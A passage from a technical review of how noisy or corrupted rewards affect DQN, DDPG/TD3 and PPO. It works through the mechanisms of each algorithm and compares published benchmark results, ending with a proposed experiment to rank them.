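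In a variant of their task, going left earns 0.1 for certain, while going right leads to ten actions that each earn −0.2 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. After 16 readings of each action, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25. Ignoring discounting, the highest estimate then averages about 0.18, so going right looks better. That average drops below 0.1 only after 27 readings of each action, or 270 in all. The noise has zero mean and doesn't change the best policy, but it biases early comparisons in favor of going right.

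Van Hasselt et al. and Döring et al. both stress that overestimating all values equally does no harm, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Noise concentrated in one part of a task should therefore distort DQN's ranking of actions more than the same amount of noise spread evenly.

The excess disappears over time only if the learning rate shrinks. A running average with a constant $\alpha = 0.1$ keeps an error of about $0.23\sigma$ however long it runs, which leaves an excess of $0.35\sigma$ with ten actions. DQN's learning rate is usually constant too, but its effect on any one estimate depends on the network.

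Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, lets the main network choose the action and the target network evaluate it:

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\big)$$

The two networks' errors are not independent, because one network is an older copy of the other and both learn from the same buffer, where a reward recorded as too high can raise both estimates. If the errors were independent, the excess in the ten-action case would be zero. The original double Q-learning randomly assigns each experience to one of two value functions, which keeps their reward errors separate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. Döring and colleagues note that double estimates can also be far too low, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that learning can settle at any of several approximate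 solutions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games tested. Double DQN, with settings tuned for DQN, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level. In two games, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply, but in Pong it played optimally despite some overestimation. The games were deterministic and the rewards clean, so these errors came from the network. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that double estimates remove the upward bias whatever the source of the errors. For reward noise, this works only if the two estimates have separate errors, which a shared replay buffer doesn't guarantee.

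The closest thing to a test with noisy rewards is a grid world that Döring and colleagues built with a highly random, low-reward region. Q-learning overestimated the actions leading there and spent much of its time inside, while double Q-learning underestimated them. A learner cannot distinguish zero-mean reward noise from a reward that really is random. Evaluating actions with a second network doesn't remove bias in the rewards. If a sensor adds 0.5 to the reward for a bad action on every visit, both networks learn the extra 0.5.

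### DDPG and the critic's errors

DDPG can't compare a continuous range of actions one by one. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, train a critic $Q$ to predict returns and an actor $\mu$ that outputs an action for each state. The critic's target is

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \mu'(s')\big)$$

where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slowly changing copies of the two networks. The actor's weights then follow the critic's slope:

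$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \text{average of } \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,\nabla_\theta \mu(s)$$

In DDPG, the reward appears only in the critic's target. The actor's update depends only on how $Q$ changes with the action, so even a small error in $Q$ can push the update in the wrong direction if the error varies quickly from one action to the next.

Suppose the true value of an action is $-a^2$, so the best action is 0, but the critic has learned $-a^2 + 0.1\sin(10a)$. The error is never larger than 0.1 and cancels out across actions. But at $a = 0$ the critic's slope is 1 instead of 0, so the actor moves to $a \approx 0.13$, where the critic's value is about 0.08 and the true value is about −0.02. The overestimate there is close to the maximum error of 0.1. DDPG has no explicit maximum in its target, but training the actor to maximize the critic's value has much the same effect, because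 it favors actions whose values are too high.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this kind of update leads to overestimation if the actor's steps are small enough and the critic isn't already too pessimistic. They also compared DDPG's value estimates with the returns the policy earned in Hopper and Walker2d, and found clear overestimation. Lillicrap and colleagues had found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones. Researchers usually test DDPG with noisy rewards on Pendulum, a simple task, so those results may understate the problem.

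*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to the Q-values of a tiny task each time it computed a target. Targets that took a maximum settled too high, whereas targets that evaluated the current policy, as DDPG's do, hardly changed. This result doesn't contradict the point above, because the noise was new each time and gave the policy no lasting error to exploit. In DDPG, the critic's weights can hold an error long enough for the actor to move towards it.

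Replay may make such errors more persistent. Fujimoto and colleagues kept every transition from a million-step run and sampled 100 of them after each step, so their algorithms used each reward about 100 times on average, compared with eight for DQN. A large network trained that often on the same rewards is more likely to fit their individual errors.

The target networks counteract this. After each update, they move a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current networks. At the $\tau = 0.005$ that Fujimoto and colleagues used, they average roughly the last 200 versions of the weights. DQN's target network is instead a copy of the main network from a single moment, including any errors it had then. When Fujimoto and colleagues varied $\tau$ in Hopper with a fixed policy, the value estimates ended up similar at every setting, but when the actor was learning too, fast-moving targets made them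 diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues also got very poor results in many tasks without target networks.

TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as a remedy, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s', \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

It also adds a small random number $\epsilon$ to the target action and updates the actor once every two critic updates. Double DQN's fix does little here because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks give nearly the same estimates.

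TD3's minimum over two critics helps only where the critics disagree. If critic $i$'s error is $c + e_i$, where $c$ is the part both critics share, then the minimum has an error of $c + \min(e_1, e_2)$, so the shared part remains in full. TD3 trains both critics on the same transitions with the same targets, so much of the error from noisy rewards is probably shared. Two critics should therefore help more with errors from the networks themselves than with errors from noisy rewards.

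Adding the random $\epsilon$, called target smoothing, could help with either kind. A standard deviation of 0.2 shrinks the $0.1\sin(10a)$ error in the example's target to about a seventh of its size. It also lowers the target by about 0.04, because it averages in some worse actions. Smoothing has little effect on an error that covers a wide range of actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed each component in turn, always with clean rewards. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

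| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic's estimate instead of the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| No target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| No delay for the actor | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Double DQN's fix instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The minimum matters most in three of the four tasks and not at all in HalfCheetah. These results show that it helps with the errors DDPG makes under clean rewards. The claim that it would help less with noisy rewards is based on the argument about shared errors.

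### PPO's averages and small steps

PPO collects a batch of steps with its current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It makes several passes over the batch to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, then discards the batch.

The reward enters through the one-step error of a value network $V$:

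$$\delta_t = \tilde r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

PPO usually combines these errors by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015):

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on $V$ for everything after it. With $\lambda = 1$ it adds up all the later observed rewards and subtracts $V(s_t)$. If each reward has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise that enters $\hat A_t$ directly has standard deviation

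$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(\gamma\lambda)^2}}$$

in a long episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $\sigma$ for $\lambda = 0$, $2.9\sigma$ for $\lambda = 0.95$, which the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a common practical choice, and $7.1\sigma$ for $\lambda = 1$.

A low $\lambda$ thus lets in less reward noise directly, but $V$ also learns from noisy rewards. If the errors in $V$ at later states are independent, they add noise with a standard deviation 0.99 times their own at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.15 times at $\lambda = 0.95$. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how accurate $V$ is. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance.

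Averaging over the batch then removes much of the noise, because each advantage is multiplied by a gradient term that averages zero and is uncorrelated from step to step. In a batch of 4,000 steps, the size Chen and colleagues used, noise of $2.9\sigma$ falls to about $0.05\sigma$ relative to the typical size of one gradient term. Further passes over the batch reuse the same errors, but the next batch has new errors.

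Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This and the value network make PPO insensitive to a constant reward offset, except where episodes can end early. The offset cancels out of $\delta_t$ once $V$ has learned it, and until then subtracting the mean removes it from the advantages.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation limits the size of the update but not the share of it that is noise. Suppose the true advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and the rewards have noise with $\sigma = 1$. The noisy advantages then have a standard deviation of 3.1, and normalisation shrinks the true part's standard deviation to 0.32. PPO still takes a step of roughly the usual size, but mostly in a random direction. If the true advantages are almost equal, normalisation can magnify even slight noise to a standard deviation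 of about 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyse this effect in GRPO, a relative of PPO for language models. The latter reports better results without the division when rewards were dense and noisy.

PPO's best-known feature is its clipped objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

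$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and a lucky error gives it a large positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once its probability reaches 0.6. On the first update from a batch every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. It matters on later passes, when it limits how far PPO can go on fitting the same errors.

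Clipping the probability ratio in PPO doesn't correct a biased reward. If a faulty sensor gives a bad action a positive advantage in every batch, the action's probability can rise by up to 20% each time, and twelve increases of 20% would take it from 0.1 to 0.89.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks with clean rewards, scaling the scores so that a random policy had 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on policy changes. The negative average was largely due to one disastrous task. Clipping clearly prevents destructive updates, and it is reasonable to expect it to do the same when noisy rewards cause them, but this experiment didn't test that.

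### Clipping and scaling the reward itself

Atari experiments often change the reward before learning starts. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the original DQN paper, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This made it easier to use one learning rate across games, but the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Van Hasselt and colleagues clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 instead.

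Suppose the true reward is 0, as on most steps of many games, and a sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Clipping to a range leaves this noise unchanged, but the 2013 rule turns almost every reading into +1 or −1 at random, which makes the noise 100 times larger. If the true reward is 1, the 2013 rule removes the same noise completely.

Clipping noisy rewards to a range can also turn zero-mean noise into bias. With noise of standard deviation 1, a true reward of 1 averages about 0.61 after clipping, because clipping cuts off the upward errors and keeps most of the downward ones. True rewards of 0 and −1 average 0 and about −0.61, so the average clipped reward is still a linear function of the true reward across these three levels. Wang and colleagues clipped their Atari rewards before applying noise to the three resulting levels, so their results don't include this effect.

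DQN implementations often clip the error $y - Q(s,a)$ as well, so that a single extreme reading can't change the network too much. The network then no longer learns the exact average. In a one-step task where 70% of readings are +1 and 30% are −1, the average is 0.4. With errors clipped to between −1 and 1, the estimate $q$ settles where $0.7(1-q) = 0.3$, at about 0.57. If the true reward is +1, clipping removes part of the bias, although the estimate is still 0 when the readings are evenly split.

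Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not reduce the effect of noise, because it scales the errors and the true differences by the same factor. It can make a network easier to train by keeping its targets in a convenient range, but PPO's normalisation cancels most of the effect on the policy.

### Which algorithm should cope best?

For zero-mean noise, these mechanisms give PPO an advantage because it doesn't choose the largest of several noisy estimates, and each observed reward directly affects only a few updates. DQN should fall further behind as the number of actions grows, or when some parts of the task are noisier than others. CartPole has two actions and the same noise everywhere, so overestimation should be mild there. DDPG looks the most exposed to noise, because its actor follows the slope of the critic's value estimates and replay can use each observed reward many times.

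Noisy rewards could also favor the off-policy algorithms. A buffer of a million transitions holds 250 times as many reward readings as a PPO batch of 4,000, and a critic that averages over them could produce better estimates from the same amount of experience. Which effect is larger probably depends on how closely the critic fits individual readings, and the mechanisms alone aren't enough to determine which it is.

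Biased noise shouldn't produce a stable ranking of PPO, DQN and DDPG. When it changes which policy earns the most observed reward, none of the safeguards in their updates can correct the error, and an algorithm that learns quickly may even do worse in a run of fixed length because it reaches the bad policy sooner.

Little direct evidence bears on these predictions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with zero-mean Gaussian noise, PPO's average clean return rose by 4% in HalfCheetah and fell by 8% in Walker2d. It also fell from −4.9 to −10.1 in Reacher, whose rewards are small compared with the noise. They didn't run DQN or DDPG on those tasks. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) adds noise of up to 10 reward units to PPO's training rewards and evaluates on clean ones. It varies the type of network but not the PPO update, so it can't show which part of the update reduces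 the effect of the noise.

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO, SAC and TD3 on the same five robot tasks. They added various kinds of noise to rewards, observations or episode lengths and reported which kind helped each algorithm most on each task. Some form of reward noise helped most in four tasks for PPO, two for SAC and none for TD3. This fits the prediction that PPO tolerates reward noise better, but the evidence is weak because they picked each winner from many settings, using ten seeds for PPO and five for the others. For example, PPO's 36% gain in HalfCheetah came from reward noise of at most 0.001 per step, and its scores varied so much between seeds that chance could explain the gain.

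## How much do PPO, DQN and DDPG lose under reward noise, and can they be ranked?

Most of the scores for these three algorithms come from experiments by Wang and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Both groups tested whether correcting the rewards helps by running each algorithm with and without a correction on tasks that algorithm could handle. The uncorrected runs, which served as controls, show how much each algorithm loses to noise, but neither group designed them to compare PPO with DQN or DDPG.

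| | 2020 experiments | 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | seven Atari games, 50 million training steps (30 million for Pong) | Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Reacher, 2 million steps |
| DDPG | Pendulum, 150,000 steps | Pendulum, 150,000 steps |
| DQN | CartPole with a 200-step limit, 10,000 steps | CartPole with a 500-step limit, 50,000 steps |
| Other algorithms | four on CartPole, one on Pendulum | none |
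| Runs per setting | mostly 3 | 50, or 20 for Gaussian and uniform noise |

The number of runs matters because two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different results. Each run uses a different random seed, which determines the initial network and all later chance events.

### PPO on simulated robots

The table shows PPO's average clean return in the robot tasks of Chen and colleagues. The experiments use 10 reward intervals, and $\omega$ is the share of rewards moved to another interval. The ± figures are standard errors, and the first row comes from runs with clean rewards.

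| $\omega$ | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| 0.1 | 2,710 ± 72 | 2,522 ± 132 | 2,030 ± 87 | −17.0 ± 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2,623 ± 69 | 1,803 ± 136 | 1,987 ± 90 | −33.4 ± 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,188 ± 94 | 948 ± 110 | 1,464 ± 75 | −42.4 ± 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1,448 ± 77 | 102 ± 88 | 1,011 ± 61 | −73.8 ± 5.9 |

In HalfCheetah, PPO loses 4% of its clean score at $\omega = 0.1$, 31% at 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.7. Walker2d looks sturdier, with a loss of 55% at the highest rate. Much of that difference comes from where each task puts its zero, though. Hopper and Walker2d give the robot a point for every step it stays upright, so a robot that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode scores about 1,000. A motionless HalfCheetah scores 0. At $\omega = 0.7$, PPO's averages in HalfCheetah and Walker2d are therefore both close to what the robot would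 get for standing still. (The averages could also hide a mix of runs that walk and runs that fall over.)

In Reacher, an arm moves its fingertip to a target and is penalized for distance and effort, so all scores are negative. PPO's total penalty more than triples at $\omega = 0.1$, while the same noise rate lowers its score by less than 10% in HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

The number of intervals makes a smaller difference. At $\omega = 0.5$, PPO scores 1,732 in Hopper with 6 intervals, 2,188 with 10 and 2,126 with 16. At $\omega = 0.7$, it scores −99 in HalfCheetah with 6 intervals and 165 with 16, but the 6-interval score has a standard error of 124.

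The size of the errors matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues also tried random replacement, with draws either from −1 to 1 or from the task's whole reward range. With 40% of rewards replaced, PPO's scores were:

| Replacement drawn from | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2,612 | 2,928 | 1,776 | −9.0 |
| the whole reward range | 2,434 | 1,511 | 1,936 | −44.5 |

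The share of wrong rewards is the same in both rows. In HalfCheetah, the smaller errors cause no visible loss, while the larger ones lower PPO's score to 42% below its clean score. The noise rate therefore doesn't predict much unless the size of the errors is also known.

All of these runs stopped at 2 million steps, so we can't tell from the scores whether the noise only slowed PPO's learning or made a different policy look best. Longer training might recover some of the loss in the first case but not in the second.

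### Gaussian noise, and the odd clean score in Hopper

Zero-mean Gaussian noise barely hurts PPO in three of the four robot tasks. With standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2, PPO scores 3,097, 2,660 and 2,453 on HalfCheetah, against 2,621 with clean rewards. The standard errors are between 216 and 256, so none of these scores is clearly below the clean one. On Walker2d it scores 2,117, 2,097 and 1,933, a loss of at most 13%. Hopper stays near 2,700 throughout. Only Reacher is clearly worse, with scores between −9.2 and −10.9. Gaussian noise is milder than noise that moves rewards between intervals, partly because it doesn't shrink the average gap between two rewards.

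PPO's loss from noise is hard to measure on Hopper because its clean score there is low. PPO beat that score in 19 of the 23 noisy settings that Chen and colleagues tried, including all 11 with Gaussian or uniform noise. The gap is nearly 600 points at $\omega = 0.1$, where the standard error is about 70. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the clean runs used a similar number of seeds.

PPO's loss in Hopper therefore depends on the baseline. At $\omega = 0.7$, its score is 32% below the clean score and 46% below the score of about 2,700 that it reaches with a little noise.

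### DDPG on Pendulum and DQN on CartPole

For the other two algorithms, Chen and colleagues report the following scores. A dash marks a rate they did not run.

| $\omega$ | DDPG on Pendulum | DQN on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | 394 ± 26 |
| 0.2 | – | 313 ± 24 |
| 0.3 | −157 ± 4 | 278 ± 26 |
| 0.4 | – | 252 ± 24 |
| 0.5 | −166 ± 8 | – |
| 0.7 | −323 ± 34 | – |
| 0.9 | −786 ± 63 | – |

DDPG's penalty hardly changes between $\omega = 0.3$ and 0.5, then doubles by 0.7 and more than doubles again by 0.9. The standard deviation between seeds (the standard error times $\sqrt{50}$) also rises, from about 25 points at $\omega = 0.3$ to about 240 at 0.7. Some runs at 0.7 probably still learned to hold the pendulum up while others failed, so the average may not describe a typical run.

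On Pendulum, DDPG tolerates reward noise up to $\omega = 0.5$ better than one would expect from how the algorithm works. But Pendulum is an easy task with only one action dimension, so the result is little evidence of how DDPG would do on a walking robot.

DQN declines from the start, and by $\omega = 0.4$ it keeps the pole up for about half of the 500 steps. Balancing still earns more reward on average at that flip rate, so DQN's losses must come from slower or less stable learning, which 50,000 training steps weren't enough to overcome.

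There is no noise-free score for DQN or DDPG, so the best corrected runs (455 for DQN and −147 for DDPG) serve as a rough baseline. Compared with these, DQN loses 13% at $\omega = 0.1$ and 45% at $\omega = 0.4$, and DDPG's penalty is 7% larger at $\omega = 0.3$. The true losses could be larger because a correction may not undo all the damage from noise.

### The 2020 scores

Wang and colleagues ran five algorithms on CartPole with the same flips from +1 to −1 and averaged the scores from the last 30 episodes of each run. The maximum score is 200.

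| Algorithm | $\omega = 0.1$ | $\omega = 0.3$ | $\omega = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 | 17.2 |
| Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 168.6 | 11.8 |
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 | 56.6 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 | 12.6 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98.1 | 28.8 | 19.2 |

Dueling DQN uses one part of its network to estimate the value of the state and another to estimate the advantage of each action. SARSA resembles Q-learning but computes its targets from the action the agent takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The cross-entropy method tries many policies and keeps the ones with the highest observed returns.

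When $\omega$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, DQN loses 7%, Q-learning 21% and the cross-entropy method 71%. All three were tested on the same task with the same noise channel, so the cross-entropy method's weakness is probably real. Each algorithm had only three runs, so the small differences mean little.

At $\omega = 0.7$ Q-learning scores highest, and the two deep networks, which did best at 0.1, are near the bottom. At this noise rate the observed rewards favour dropping the pole at once. DQN's score of 17.2 is therefore a sign that it learned this behaviour well, and Q-learning's 56.6 may only mean that it had not finished learning it after 10,000 steps. These scores don't show that Q-learning is more robust.

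On Pendulum, DDPG scored −1.03 at $\omega = 0.1$ and −1.23 at 0.3, while NAF, a version of Q-learning for continuous actions, scored −4.48 and −4.52. These look like averages per step, since a whole episode normally scores below −100. The two algorithms' scores can't be compared directly, because DDPG's rewards had rand-one noise and NAF's had rand-all noise.

PPO's scores on five Atari games fall much faster than its scores on the robots.

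| Game | $\omega = 0.1$ | $\omega = 0.3$ | $\omega = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 538 | 495 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 920 | 380 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 2,600 | 127 |
| MsPacman | 1,709 | 1,110 | 492 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 409 | 0 |

PPO's score falls by between 26% (Carnival) and 71% (Alien) when the noise rate $\omega$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Wang and colleagues plotted true-reward curves only for Pong, so the other games have no clean scores to show how much PPO had already lost at $\omega = 0.1$.

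The reward scheme may explain why the games suffer so much. After clipping, the reward in these games is 0 on most steps and 1 when the agent scores. If the channel flips the two values symmetrically, the average observed reward is

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid r] = \omega + (1-2\omega)\,r$$

At $\omega = 0.1$, every step on which nothing happens earns 0.1 on average. Suppose a good player scores on one step in 50. Its observed reward averages 0.116 per step, of which scoring adds only 0.016. Ignoring discounting, a player who never scores but survives 20% longer has a higher observed return. So even mild noise could teach PPO to stay alive instead of collecting points.

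At $\omega = 0.7$, scoring lowers the average observed reward from 0.7 to 0.3, so an agent that maximises observed reward should avoid scoring. The score of exactly 0 in Seaquest is consistent with this. The explanation is a guess, because the Atari experiments also included asymmetric noise, and an agent that learned nothing could also score 0.

### Why these scores don't give a ranking

Between $\omega = 0.1$ and 0.3, where both papers have data for PPO and DQN, the choice of task affects the loss more than any difference between the two algorithms that these data could reveal. PPO loses 2% in Walker2d, 3% in Hopper, 29% in HalfCheetah and 71% in Alien. DQN loses 7% in the 2020 experiments and 29% in the 2025 ones, both within PPO's range.

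No task in either paper has scores for more than one of the three algorithms, partly because DQN and DDPG need different kinds of action. PPO handles both kinds and could have allowed an indirect comparison, but neither group ran it on CartPole or Pendulum.

The noise also differs in strength at the same $\omega$. At $\omega = 0.3$, 40% of a true reward gap survives DQN's flips, whereas about two thirds survives in the 10-interval robot tasks and in Pendulum, if the errors spread evenly. To give PPO and DDPG roughly the treatment that DQN gets at 0.3, one has to look at their scores at 0.5. This changes the picture considerably:

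- At $\omega = 0.3$, PPO keeps 97% of its $\omega = 0.1$ score in Hopper and 98% in Walker2d, compared with 71% for DQN, so PPO looks much better.
- With PPO at $\omega = 0.5$ instead, it keeps 81% in Hopper, 72% in Walker2d and 38% in HalfCheetah, and DQN's 71% is in the middle.

Matching the surviving gap shows that PPO's apparent lead over DQN depends on the units. It is only a partial fix, because the channels also differ in variance and in how they interact with the end of an episode.

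DDPG's rank depends on how its score is scaled. It is fragile in relative terms, because its penalty on Pendulum doubles between $\omega = 0.3$ and 0.7. As a share of the possible score range, however, it loses the least of the three. The lowest possible score on Pendulum is about −3,260, so the same change covers only 5% of the range, while DQN's decline from 394 to 278 covers 23% of CartPole's range.

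Training length differs too. In the 2025 experiments, PPO trained on 2 million rewards, DDPG on 150,000 and DQN on 50,000. If noise mainly slows learning, PPO has a clear advantage over DQN because it received 40 times as many rewards.

Finally, implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently under the same noise, so these results support few conclusions about DQN in general. At $\omega = 0.3$, with the same reward flips, DQN reached 87% of the maximum score on CartPole in 2020 and 56% in 2025. The shorter episode limit in 2020 explains some of the difference, since a policy that always balances for 278 steps would get a perfect score under a 200-step limit. The groups also used different software, network settings and training lengths.

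### Several algorithms on the same tasks

Khraishi and Okhrati provide a fairer test, because their runs of PPO, SAC and TD3 share the same tasks and the same reward noise. Each run lasted a million steps, and the scores come from separate noise-free episodes. They were testing whether noise helps, but the results can equally be used to measure harm. The table shows the scores without noise and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to every reward, averaged over ten seeds for PPO and five for SAC and TD3.

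| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,686 → 1,810 | 9,515 → 10,623 | 10,124 → 9,203 |
| Hopper | 1,470 → 1,878 | 2,928 → 2,484 | 2,935 → 3,387 |
| Humanoid | 754 → 683 | 4,072 → 4,722 | 4,801 → 5,159 |
| Pusher | −58 → −64 | −23 → −24 | −30 → −39 |
| Walker2d | 1,806 → 2,405 | 4,767 → 4,599 | 4,016 → 3,914 |

PPO improves on three tasks, and SAC and TD3 improve on two each. Most of these changes are probably due to chance. For example, PPO's Hopper score with noise has a standard deviation of 1,280 between seeds, so the standard error is about 400, as large as the apparent gain.

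Other results from the same experiments confirm how much luck is involved. PPO did worse than its clean score on all five tasks, by 15% on average, when half of the rewards had this noise, but about 10% better on average when every reward had it. It's hard to see why less noise would do more harm. TD3's results are even stranger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a tenth of the rewards lowered its score by 34% on average, while noise a thousand times larger on every reward lowered it by about 4%. One or two failed runs out of five would be enough to produce this.

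The clearest loss is TD3's on Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. TD3 scored −30 with clean rewards and did worse at five of the six noise frequencies. With half of the rewards noisy, it scored −41, a drop of about three standard errors. SAC's score barely changed on the same task, and PPO's change was within its margin of error.

TD3's reward averages about −0.3 per step in Pusher and about 10 in HalfCheetah, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is more than three times the size of the typical reward in Pusher and a tenth of it in HalfCheetah. The same thing happened to PPO in Reacher in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. In the tasks with larger rewards (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the two papers agree on PPO. At a standard deviation of 1, its average rose in five of six comparisons and fell by 5% in the other. So there's decent evidence that PPO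 copes with zero-mean noise of this size in these tasks, and that noise is more harmful when rewards are small. TD3's loss on Pusher also fits the expectation that DDPG's relatives are more vulnerable to reward noise, but one task and five seeds can't establish it.

The papers disagree about where noise appears to help PPO. In Hopper, nine of the twelve Gaussian reward noise settings that Khraishi and Okhrati tried scored below the clean average, whereas noise mostly raised scores in the 2025 results. In Walker2d, eleven of their twelve settings scored above the clean average, whereas Chen and colleagues found that noise mostly lowered PPO's score. All twelve settings are compared with the same clean average from ten seeds, so if those seeds were unlucky, every kind of noise would look beneficial. The 2025 Hopper result is based on many more seeds, so the software or its settings are a more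 likely cause there. Noise doesn't seem to help PPO in Hopper in general.

An algorithm that loses only a small percentage of its score to noise can still score poorly. On all five tasks, SAC and TD3 scored higher with noise on every reward than PPO did with clean rewards. Either is therefore a better choice than PPO on these tasks if the only constraint is a limit of a million steps of noisy experience. But Khraishi and Okhrati report that most PPO runs took under an hour, while SAC took about half a day, so PPO could run for far more steps in the same computing time.

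In their benchmark, Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with zero-mean Gaussian noise on the rewards and concluded that training with such disturbances may improve performance in undisturbed tests. They used three seeds and gave the larger noise level as 0.15 in one place and 0.5 in another. Both values are small compared with the noise in the other two papers. They also report that SAC gets worse "under a disturbance attack", without specifying that the attack targeted the reward. In a two-agent version of HalfCheetah, two multi-agent forms of PPO did worse when the agents' states, actions or rewards were noisy. These results don't allow a comparison of PPO with SAC under reward noise.

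The PPO implementations in these experiments also differ. Gu and colleagues rescale the rewards but not the advantages. Khraishi and Okhrati normalise the advantages and make 10 passes over each batch of 2,048 steps, while Chen and colleagues allow up to 80 training iterations on each batch of 4,000. More passes give PPO more chances to fit the errors in a batch, so these settings could plausibly affect how much noise it tolerates.

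### An experiment that could rank them

A proper comparison needs tasks that all three algorithms can attempt. Pendulum would work if DQN chose from, say, nine fixed levels of torque while DDPG used the full range. Running PPO on both versions would show how much changing the action space matters by itself. CartPole could likewise have a continuous force for DDPG. Only CartPole's episodes can end early, so using both tasks would also show whether a constant shift in the rewards affects the algorithms differently.

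A harder task is also necessary, because DDPG's value estimates are less accurate on harder tasks. HalfCheetah has six joints, so three settings per joint would give DQN 729 actions. That would severely test the prediction that noise reduces DQN's performance more as the number of actions grows.

The experimenters should describe the noise by its effect on the rewards instead of by $\omega$: the share of a true reward gap that remains, the constant shift, and the standard deviation relative to the spread of rewards in the task. They could then vary one of these at a time. They should also run every algorithm with clean rewards, and put equal effort into tuning each one on clean rewards before the noisy runs begin. A channel that reverses the best policy would also be worth including. All three algorithms should fail under it, and one that appears not to fail has probably just learned too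 slowly.

Scores should come from noise-free test episodes. They could be scaled so that 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the algorithm's own score when trained without reward noise, which would account for tasks having different zero points. The raw scores matter too, for the reason SAC and TD3 illustrate. Recording both throughout training, until the curves flatten, would distinguish slower learning from a worse final policy.

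The number of runs follows from the existing data. PPO's HalfCheetah scores at $\omega = 0.1$ have a standard deviation of about 930 between seeds and an average of about 2,520. For an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of size $d$ at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 930}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. That comes to about 54 for a loss of 20% and 215 for a loss of 10%. With three runs per condition, only losses above about 84% would be reliably visible. Comparing the losses of two algorithms takes twice as many runs, because four averages are involved instead of two: about 107 per condition for a difference of 20 percentage points, if the other algorithm's scores vary as much as PPO's.

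PPO is fast enough to make 107 runs practical. Chen and colleagues needed 26 minutes per run, so 107 runs would take about 46 hours on one of their processors. At the speeds Khraishi and Okhrati report for TD3, 107 runs could take up to 1,300 hours, which is perhaps why none of these papers used that many seeds for an off-policy algorithm on a walking robot.

An extra condition for DQN and DDPG would test the cause of the losses as well as their size. The experimenters could store the true reward in the replay buffer and add new noise each time the algorithm samples it. If DDPG does much better this way, its critic had been fitting the individual errors in the buffer. If its performance doesn't change, the losses have another cause, perhaps how the actor exploits the critic's estimates.

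## Can the true reward be recovered from known or estimated error rates?

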